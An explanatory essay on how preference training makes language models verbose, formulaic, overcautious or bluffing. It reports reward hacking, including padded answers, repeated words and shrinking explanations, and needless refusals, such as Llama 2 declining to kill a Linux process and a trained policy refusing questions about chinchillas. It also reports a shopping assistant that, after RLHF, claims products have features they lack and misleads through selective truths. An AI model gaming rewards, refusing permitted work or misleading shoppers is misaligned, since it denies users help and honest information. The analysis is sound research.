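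Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models directly. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the results. This lowered the skew for length by 15.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 29.7. Disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, and zero is well inside the confidence interval for that change. Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for longer answers to 45.2%, still above the human rate, and lowered scores on a standard test of reward models by about 0.9%. They did not train any policies against the corrected reward models, so we don't know how much shorter the answers would become.

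### Length without a reward model

Some methods never train a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the human comparisons themselves. It relies on a rearrangement of the formula for the best penalized policy:

r(y) = λ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant

so any policy implies a reward: the responses that it has made more probable are the ones that score well. The constant is the same for two responses to one prompt and drops out of the comparison. DPO changes the policy until this implied reward is higher for the responses that people chose than for those they rejected.

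In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with DPO and two related methods, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest policy got worse almost at once, and the largest was the most resistant. The study did measure a fall in quality, although the judge was a language model.

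To measure how much of the implied reward comes from length, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts log[π(y)/π₀(y)] from the length of the response. The line fit much better for the 1-billion-parameter policy than for the two larger ones, and better when the KL penalty was strong. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to change, learns mainly the simplest features available. If so, a strong penalty keeps a policy near its starting point but makes length a larger share of the small change that remains. Singhal and colleagues' runs give this mixed support, because a stronger penalty raised the share of the reward gain due to length on RLCD but lowered it on WebGPT.

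Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. This changed how win rate traded off against distance, but win rate still rose and then fell, and they suspect the correction may even have made the fall worse. Length is thus one cue among several, and optimization can shift to the others when developers block it.

### Comparing answers of equal length

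An evaluator that favours long answers makes a long-winded policy look better than it is, so researchers need a way to ask how two policies would compare at the same length. The OpenAI team that produced the overoptimized Reddit summaries did this in 2020 with a logistic regression on its human comparisons. The regression predicts the winner from which policies wrote the two summaries and from the ratio of their lengths:

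log-odds that A beats B = a − b + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here a and b stand for the quality of the two policies, and c for how much length affects the judges' preferences. After fitting all three, the researchers set the length ratio to 1, which makes its logarithm zero and leaves only a − b.

Suppose policy A is compared with policy B 200 times. In half of the comparisons A's summary is twice as long as B's, and A wins 70%. In the other half it is 1.25 times as long, and A wins 60%. A's raw win rate is therefore 65%. The log-odds of A winning are 0.85 and 0.41 in the two halves, and the logarithms of the length ratios are 0.69 and 0.22, so the line through these two points has slope c = 0.44/0.47, or 0.94. Extending the line to equal length gives log-odds of 0.41 − 0.94 × 0.22, or 0.20, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. Length therefore accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage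 points by which A's raw win rate exceeds 50%.

No comparison in this example involved summaries of equal length, so the 55% is accurate only if the line continues straight. The OpenAI team relied less on this kind of extrapolation by keeping only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that their lengths overlapped with those of the policies' summaries. When the team controlled for length, the policies trained with human feedback had a smaller lead, but people still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones.

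Correcting for length can also remove a real difference in quality. On news articles, labellers gave an average quality of 6.23 out of 7 to the article's first three sentences and only 5.54 to the human-written highlights that served as reference summaries. The opening sentences were about 50% longer. A similar regression, using quality scores instead of wins, estimated that they would score 5.68 at the length of the highlights, so length accounted for about four fifths of their lead. But when the researchers read 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, they found that 13 of the highlights had left out a key point of the article. Much of the extra length was therefore useful. A length-controlled score shows which policy is better at equal length, but not whether the additional words were worth reading.

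### When the reward points the other way

Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta found that reinforcement learning does not inherently favour long answers (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, December 2025). They trained models to decide whether posts and accounts broke a policy. Each model explained its reasoning before giving a true-or-false label, and in the simplest version it was rewarded for a correct label. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some nearly disappeared.

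Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking because the policy went straight to the part of the response that earned the reward. But a reward that ignores the explanation doesn't favour a short one, so something else must have favoured shorter explanations. They mention a length-dependent bias in the training algorithm, which they tried to reduce, but they do not separate its effect from that of the reward. They also used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the explanations near their original length.

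Rewarding length brought the explanations back, but they were only partly useful. Of the two models tested, the one with 7 billion parameters improved from 0.47 to 0.54 on F1, a score that combines how many violations a model catches with how often the violations it reports are real. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.49. With an added reward for explanations that met written criteria for sound reasoning, both models reached about 0.60. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, but the pattern suggests that the content of the explanations mattered more than their length.

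Answers can also get longer because the reward explicitly requires length. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, October 2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and gave them a point if the response was between 150 and 400 tokens long. Early in training, some runs reached that length by adding blank lines or repeating the same reasoning step. Once a policy had settled into this, training could collapse and never recover. Sinha and colleagues then gave half a point starting at 100 tokens, so that the policy could lengthen its answers gradually, and no points for responses with more than five line breaks in a row. The paper doesn't report how often the problem occurred, so it offers little evidence of how likely it is.

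In all these experiments, answer length depended on what the evaluator rewarded. Policies wrote longer answers when the reward model scored them higher, shorter explanations when only the label counted, and more tokens when a rule counted tokens.

### Waste, or cover for an error

Most added length is nearly as easy to notice and get past as a run of blank lines. It damages the answer's form, but a reader in a hurry can skim it. However, the reader can't tell at a glance which of the extra sentences are wrong.

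Extra length does more harm when it adds claims, because each one may be wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 90% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 67% of the time. The padded answer on exercise gives a daily minimum in minutes, which the short one did not, and the reader has to trust that number or look it up. As the moderation models' explanations got shorter, their measured rate of factual errors fell, but Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the explanations containing fewer statements that could be wrong. The reasoning was no better grounded in the policy. An evaluator that counts errors per answer will therefore give brief models scores that are too high, and one that counts good points will do the same for wordy models.

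Short answers can hide mistakes too. A moderator who receives only the label "true" has no reasoning to check, so they can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

An answer can also be accurate throughout and still fail its reader because it is too long. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may get six correct paragraphs on what each one does, with the warning about combining them in the seventh. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether readers overlook warnings or errors in longer answers, so any estimate of how often this happens is a guess. Padding does the most harm in cases like this, and a reward model that gives the whole answer a single score won't necessarily penalize it.

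## Why does the writing become formulaic?

Training can exaggerate other surface features besides length. Many chatbots break their answers into bullet points, put key phrases in bold, add emojis, open with "Certainly!" and use the same few words and sentence patterns whatever the subject. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture by Lambert, compares three open models before and after preference training. Their answers tended to be one long block of prose before the training, but afterwards they gave the same facts under headers and in numbered lists, which Lambert considers easier to read.

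Sometimes a developer wants such a style. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena. By Lambert's account, it wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, and it came second. The version Meta released had a more reasonable tone, and the Arena later ranked it far down the leaderboard.

### Favoured words

A model's writing habit can be much stronger than the preference that seems to have caused it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model, one from before instruction and preference training and one from after, by having both finish 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. The later version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often and "nuanced" 84 times as often, though the figure for "nuanced" is uncertain because the earlier version used it only about once in 2.3 million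 words. Of the 814 words that became significantly more common, 813 were also more common in the later version's text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length, with many of the favoured words in one version and few in the other. They recruited most participants from African countries, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Participants chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

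Even that slight preference, 52.4%, is uncertain. Each participant rated up to 20 pairs, so the ratings are not independent, and the main significance test does not account for this. A second analysis does, but it tests whether the figure differs from zero instead of from 50%. Based on the reported standard error, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. When the wordier vocabulary included "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

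### How a small bonus becomes a habit

If the 52.4% is real, could it turn a rare word into a constant one? Suppose a reward model adds b points to any answer with a certain feature and otherwise scores answers with and without it alike. By the earlier formula for the best penalized policy, every response with the feature gains an extra factor of exp(b/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and the odds of seeing the feature change by the same factor:

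new odds = old odds × exp(b/λ)

Reward models learn scores in log-odds, so a preference rate gives a rough value for b. A rate of 52.4% gives a b of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. People chose lists 65.5% of the time in the training comparisons described earlier, which gives a b of about 0.64. The table assumes a feature initially appears in 2% of answers and uses three penalty weights from published experiments.

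| How often people prefer the feature | Bonus b | Share of answers with it, λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 0.10 | 5% | 12% | 99.7% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same slight preference can leave a feature rare or make it nearly universal, depending on the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a 2025 paper, includes a proof that a penalized optimum never removes any response completely. But at odds of 300 to one, few readers would see a response without the feature. Like the earlier figures for an ideal optimum, the table shows what is possible and doesn't predict how any particular model will behave.

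### Bold type, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how evaluators respond to format alone. They removed one format at a time from chatbot answers, producing 200 otherwise identical pairs for each format. An unbiased evaluator would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis in 87% of pairs, and did the same for links. Six of the seven evaluators favoured bold type, four of them more than 95% of the time. The preference for emojis ranged from 15% to 97% across evaluators, so a policy's habits may depend on which evaluator its developers used.

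These rates measure how consistently an evaluator prefers a format, but the formula requires the size of the reward bonus for that format. A reward model could pick the bolded version every time by a tiny margin. Not every such preference is a mistake, since people shared the reward models' 89.5% preference for structured answers.

Very little biased data is enough to make a reward model score answers with lists higher. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on at most 71,600 comparisons that contained no bold type or lists, and it chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. They then added comparisons in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one, so the reward model could learn only about format from them. Adding 0.14%, or at most about 100 comparisons, raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%.

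Policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold type and lists. The increase was largest with online training, in which the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, an online policy was about as biased as one trained offline on 60,000. Each new round starts from a policy that already uses more bold type and lists, so there are more such answers for the reward model to score highly.

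Deleting every comparison that contained bold type or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at judging responses. It worked better to train the reward model to give two scores, one for format and one for everything else, and then discard the format score. This cut the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss on a standard test.

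### The goblins

The best-documented case of a word habit comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but the totals did not look alarming.

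Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found most of them in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word appeared about 78 times as often as in the rest of ChatGPT.

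The instructions explain part of this, since a playful writer may well mention a goblin. To look for other causes, the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with creatures higher than those without. OpenAI does not report how much higher, so outsiders cannot put a value for b into the formula.

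This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same network writes both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in the other. If training raised the log-odds of creature words by the same amount in both settings, both rates would grow by about the same factor while they were still low, which is the pattern OpenAI saw.

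OpenAI describes the process as a loop of five steps. First, playful answers earn a higher reward. Second, some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The score covers the whole answer, so training makes the word more likely along with the jokes. Third, the word appears more often in the answers the policy writes during training, so there are more chances to reinforce it. Fourth, developers reuse some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. SFT copies the examples' quirks as well as their merits, even without a reward for the word. Fifth, the resulting model uses the word even more readily, and its answers can become examples for the next model.

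The main evidence for the last two steps comes from GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing the two words. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction in Codex to limit mentions of creatures.

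This account is unusually strong evidence because outsiders can rarely examine a company's rewards, training runs and data together. It is not a controlled experiment, though, because OpenAI reports no training run that was identical except for omitting the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also acknowledges that a single mention of a goblin could be charming, and it reports no fall in the accuracy or usefulness of the answers.

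A model can pick up a habit through imitation even where nobody has identified a reward for it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno of one open model's stories, which repeatedly featured a lighthouse and a character called Elias. They traced the cliché to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

### What current models do

In April 2026, the critical review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* described the direct evidence on the newest releases as uneven. Two studies have since added some. One of them, *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), gave eighteen models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each. The words that marked earlier chatbots have largely faded. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did in collections of text from before ChatGPT. But the models still used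 far more em dashes, averaging between 1.5 and 16.5 per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.04 in the human collections. Those collections include old emails and tweets, however, which are a poor guide to how people punctuate an essay.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", a pattern that English readers also associate with chatbots. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did in a collection of forum answers, essays and exam solutions. Many uses were helpful. For example, a user whose processor upgrade made no difference will want to know that the bottleneck is the disk, not the processor. But of 307 uses by the models, four were wrong and 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, mostly because nothing in the context suggested X or because the answer had already dealt with it. Of 33 human uses, a third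 were unnecessary.

Evaluators seem to reward "not X, but Y" for its sound. Three of the five reward models preferred it to the reordered "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of untied comparisons, even though no correction was needed. Two LLM judges favored the pattern about as much when the context gave no reason for it as when it did. The pattern also became more common after SFT in all five open model families that Peng and colleagues examined, and more common again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version. But ten of the twelve open models still used it less than people did. Public training recipes therefore make the pattern more common, but not as common as it is in commercial models, and the comparison cannot show which training stage caused the difference.

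Counting such patterns by machine can mislead. When *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) tested a simple counter for "not…but" in Italian, 82% of the counter's hits in model-written text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text. Raw counts would therefore overstate how often people use such corrections.

### A taste for the familiar

Why would people reward stock phrasing at all? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that they prefer text that feels familiar. From a public dataset they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. They then used two base models, which have had no preference training, to measure how typical each answer was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. In symbols, with y for the answer and π₀ for its probability under the base model, they model the reward as

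reward = true quality + α log π₀(y)

and estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Putting this reward into the formula for the best penalized policy gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(true quality/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the starting distribution. Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is twice λ, so that γ is 3. After training, the most familiar joke has a probability of 78%, and the other two have fallen to 17% and 5%.

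The fitted values cannot be used directly in this formula, because they come from per-token probabilities while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If α applies to the average over an answer's tokens, its effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, γ would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token answer. The theory would then explain repetition in short answers, such as a model that keeps naming California and Texas when asked for a US state, better than it explains why essays sound alike.

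Some of the newest evidence conflicts with the idea that formulaic writing comes from a preference for easy, familiar text. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that most frontier models overuse rare word combinations and constructions that readers find hard to process, such as nouns turned into verbs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models, rather than losing variety, give answers more varied than the data they should match.

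### When every answer is acceptable and all are alike

For most of these habits, nobody has measured a fall in gold reward. The studies of format, favoured words and "not X, but Y" counted how often a feature appeared or recorded which version evaluators chose, so they are not evidence of overoptimization in the strict sense, which requires such a fall. Some of the changes, such as headers in a long technical answer, are probably improvements.

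Gold reward cannot detect a loss of variety because it scores one answer at a time. If ten people ask for a short story and all receive the same good one, the average score is as high as if they had received ten different stories of the same quality. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated web page, argues that the problem persists because the default answer looks better and the harm is visible only across a large collection of answers.

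Roongta and colleagues gave each model the same task repeatedly, which revealed some of this repetition. A model in the middle of the range began about half of its attempts at a task with the same five words. Mistral Large did so in about nine out of ten attempts, and greetings such as "Hi Carol" explain little of that. Yet all eighteen models used a more varied vocabulary within their texts than the human writers did, so someone reading a single email would have no reason to suspect a formula.

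*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding that, after preference training, 40% to 79% of questions on a test of common misconceptions drew answers that all meant the same thing. That uniformity is appropriate when a question has one true answer, but it is more clearly a problem in fiction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes a 2024 experiment in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

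The harm from formulaic output is easiest to calculate when a model attempts a hard problem several times. If it succeeds 30% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If all ten follow the same line of reasoning, and so succeed or fail together, the figure stays at 30%. A test that grades single attempts would give the same score in both cases. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that repeated sampling helps with mathematical proofs only if the attempts differ. *PRISM* (2026) explains that training suffers too, because a policy that keeps producing variants of one solution leaves training with no new solutions to reinforce.

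Much of the variety survives in the trained model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for many answers worked about equally well.

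## Why do some models hedge and others bluff?

Training affects what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, or when it isn't clear that it should give one. Suppose a shopper asks an online assistant whether a vacuum cleaner has a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust, and the assistant's product data don't cover filters. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Behaviour | Example reply | Evaluator that rewards it |
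|---|---|---|
| Stating real uncertainty | "The listing doesn't give the filter type." | One that takes off points for wrong answers |
| Making a vague claim | "Many owners find it may help with dust." | One that objects only to provable errors |
| Refusing needlessly | "I can't advise on health products." | One that likes refusals whatever the question |
| Guessing confidently | "Yes, it has one." | One that counts right answers and ignores wrong ones, or can't check |

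People often call the first three replies hedging, but only the first tells the shopper what the assistant knows.

Human raters can push a model towards either hedging or bluffing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that InstructGPT sometimes said a simple question had no single answer even when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work on the opposite bias, in which annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and reward models inherit the preference. Both accounts can be true, since raters will probably look for humility if their instructions mention it but may not otherwise.

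### Refusing to discuss chinchillas

Anthropic's early assistants often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. A well-known example of needless refusal came from Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. When a user asked for help killing a Linux process (stopping a running program), the model refused to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being".

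Lambert lists hedging and over-refusal among the signs of an over-optimized chatbot, but attributes Llama 2's refusals mostly to an overly cautious period of development. Safety was one of the things developers could really steer with RLHF at the time, and they emphasized it heavily. Lambert adds that over-refusal "faded very fast as a story", which describes public attention. The lecture gives no refusal rates for newer models, although researchers now have tests for needless refusal, such as XSTest.

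Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, produced extreme over-caution in an experiment. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary chatbot conversations. They then trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of replies, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and ran reinforcement learning on a roughly equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

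Three of the printed examples use harmless questions: what chinchillas are like as pets, whether cars imported from Japan or South Korea are more valuable than other imports, and how to put out food for wild deer. The starting policy answered all three. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, with no KL penalty, the policy began every reply with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request" and then discussed ethical principles. The reply about deer offered sympathy for people struggling with substance use. All three replies ended by repeating advice to "reach out for help and support" at length. A policy trained against the same kind of reward model with a KL penalty answered all three questions normally.

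This resembles the Reddit summaries that all ended in a plea for help, and the cause may be similar. When a request is harmful, a reply that refuses, appeals to ethics and offers support often wins the comparison. A reward model could learn to score such sentences highly without learning that the request has to be harmful. Miao and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that reward hacking was more common on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts.

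They detect hacked replies in two ways. One is to have GPT-4 read the replies and look for excessive caution, off-target content and repetition. The other is statistical and relies on a reward model that they built to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. This reward model represents each reply internally as a list of numbers, s. They calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists over the starting policy's replies, and then measure how unusual a new reply is:

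D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D, the Mahalanobis distance, measures deviations relative to the normal spread. For example, suppose s contains only two uncorrelated numbers, and a reply is 2 standard deviations from the mean on one and 2.5 on the other. Then D² is 4 + 6.25, or 10.25. If ordinary replies follow a bell curve, only 1% have a D² above 9.21, so the method flags this reply as an outlier.

With the ordinary reward model, the share of replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacked stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also compared the policy's replies with those of the starting policy, and the policy's win rate fell markedly in the later stages. Over-caution was therefore part of a measured fall in quality, though GPT-4 both labelled the hacked replies and judged quality.

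The distance can also miss bad replies, because it measures how much a reply differs from the starting policy's replies rather than whether it is worse. A calm, fluent answer with the wrong date would probably look ordinary and go undetected.

Over-caution can also be hard to judge. When asked, "Do you have a lot of sex?", the policy trained with the paper's own reward model refuses, warns against abusing women and advises the user to get help. The paper calls this "a strong ethical response". It also criticizes the replies about cars and deer for lacking information on chinchillas.

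### Selling the wrong vacuum cleaner

Vague claims are harder to catch than refusals because each one may be true. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment disagreed with people about vague answers more than half the time, so training could easily reward vagueness by mistake. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats vagueness as one form of bullshit, which the paper defines, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

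Their main experiment uses a simulated shop. A shopper choosing between three products can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of features. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product and varied the one feature that the shopper wanted, so that the assistant's data listed it as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. They did this for 1,200 shopping scenarios, making 3,600 in all. They tested two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction, and a language model classified what the assistant claimed about the feature. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

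| Feature in the assistant's data | Assistant claims it is present, before → after RLHF | Assistant leaves it open | Assistant claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before RLHF, when the assistant's data didn't show whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, it usually left the question open. Afterwards it did so less than a tenth of the time, and it mostly claimed that the feature was present even when its data listed it as absent. The older, 7-billion-parameter model changed similarly. The share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Shoppers who can't see the features are happier to hear that the cheapest product has the one they want, and the policy learned to tell them that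 it does.

Liang and colleagues also had a language model check the replies for four forms of bullshit:

- empty rhetoric: fluent, persuasive language with no substance
- weasel words: vague qualifiers, such as "studies suggest" or "may help", that avoid a firm statement
- paltering: true statements selected to mislead
- unverified claims: confident assertions without evidence

A printed example of paltering involves a shopper who insists on a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant explained that options A and C had one and that C, at $302, was the cheaper of the two. After RLHF, it recommended option B, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". B's filter type was unspecified. The assistant mentioned C only as another great option that cost a bit more, and never said that C had the filter. (It also called B popular with customers, which nothing in its data supported, so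 the example isn't pure paltering.)

To estimate the harm, Liang and colleagues regressed the shopper's utility, a score for how good the final purchase was, on the four forms. Each coefficient is the expected change in utility when a reply contains that form and the other three stay fixed.

| Form | Reported increase in frequency after RLHF | Change in utility, before RLHF | Change in utility, after RLHF |
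|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

After RLHF, paltering was much more common and was associated with nearly twice as large a drop in shoppers' utility. Weasel words and empty rhetoric were not linked to any measurable drop. This suggests that vague phrases did little harm and that shoppers lost out mainly through selective truths and unsupported claims, though these associations may not be causal. The paper also doesn't report how shoppers' average utility changed during training. It compares only one point before RLHF with one after, so it can't show whether quality peaked and then fell.

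The increases were smaller, between 4% and 10%, on a second set of scenarios with 100 different assistant roles and on a set of political questions. Weasel words were the most common of the four forms in political answers, appearing in 36% to 83% of replies about political opinions across five well-known models from 2024. Some of that is surely appropriate, because "many people argue" can accurately describe a dispute about values.

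### Can anyone measure indifference to truth?

Liang and colleagues also propose a single number, the Bullshit Index, for how little a model's claims depend on what it believes. To estimate belief, they ask the model directly whether a statement is true and read off the probability p that it gives to "yes". They then record y, which is 1 if the assistant's reply claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed the opposite. With r as the correlation between p and y,

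Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

A model that says what it believes has an r near 1, and one that consistently says the opposite has an r near −1. The index is close to 0 in both cases because the model's claims still depend on its beliefs. It is close to 1 when the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. In the shopping experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped reporting what they believed, rather than become much more confused about the products.

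That conclusion depends on how well p captures belief, and it may not capture it well. The value of p comes from the probability of the first token of a forced answer, which the paper acknowledges may not fully reflect a model's uncertainty. In the shop, the question about belief allows only "yes" or "no", although the correct answer is often that the data don't specify the feature. The index also has no value of y for an honest "I don't know".

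The index is even less informative on the second set of scenarios. Liang and colleagues restricted that analysis to products with a known drawback, which an honest assistant should always disclose. A model that did so would always have a y of 1, and its correlation would be undefined because y never varies. A model that nearly always disclosed the drawback could easily have a very weak correlation, and so an index near 1. The reported values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o therefore can't establish that these models are indifferent to truth.

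Those values also don't match the correlations printed beside them. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives an r of −0.48, which would make the index 0.52. All six pairs in the table fit the formula if each correlation is divided by ten, so a misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation.

People barely agree on what counts as each of the four forms of bullshit. Ten participants judged each of 30 replies for each form. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.03, for weasel words, to 0.18. The language model's labels matched the majority vote in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed. In a second study, participants mostly endorsed the labels, but they had read the model's reasoning first, which probably influenced them.

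Most of these objections don't apply to the table of claims about product features, because it doesn't depend on measuring belief or judging which phrases are weasel words. But the results may not generalize, since the experiment trained only two small models to please shoppers who couldn't check what they heard, and other evaluators may reward other things.

Instructions can also cause misleading sales talk, without RLHF. When Liang and colleagues told commercial models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, all four forms of it became more common with no further training. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Having the models reason before they answered made empty rhetoric and paltering more common.

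### Why a guess beats silence

A grader with the correct answers can catch false claims but still reward bluffing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame how most benchmarks award points. As an example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The problem starts before reward training. A base model learns to imitate text, and nothing about a person's name helps it work out their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and RLHF has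 reduced some kinds of error, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But models still guess a lot after this training, and that needs explaining.

Under the usual grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". Over 100 questions where each guess has a 20% chance of being right, a model that always guesses gets about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements.

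Exact grading also gives no credit for an honest but vague answer. The real birthday is in autumn, but "sometime in autumn" would earn nothing, whereas "September 30" might be right. A human rater who can't check the date may accept either reply, so exact graders and human raters can encourage opposite behavior.

Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing errors. Several benchmarks also use language models as graders, which can accept wrong answers and so raise the average score for guessing. If a grader accepted a tenth of wrong answers, the guess with a 20% chance of being right would earn 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 points on average.

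Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to take off points for errors and tell the model how many. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so

expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

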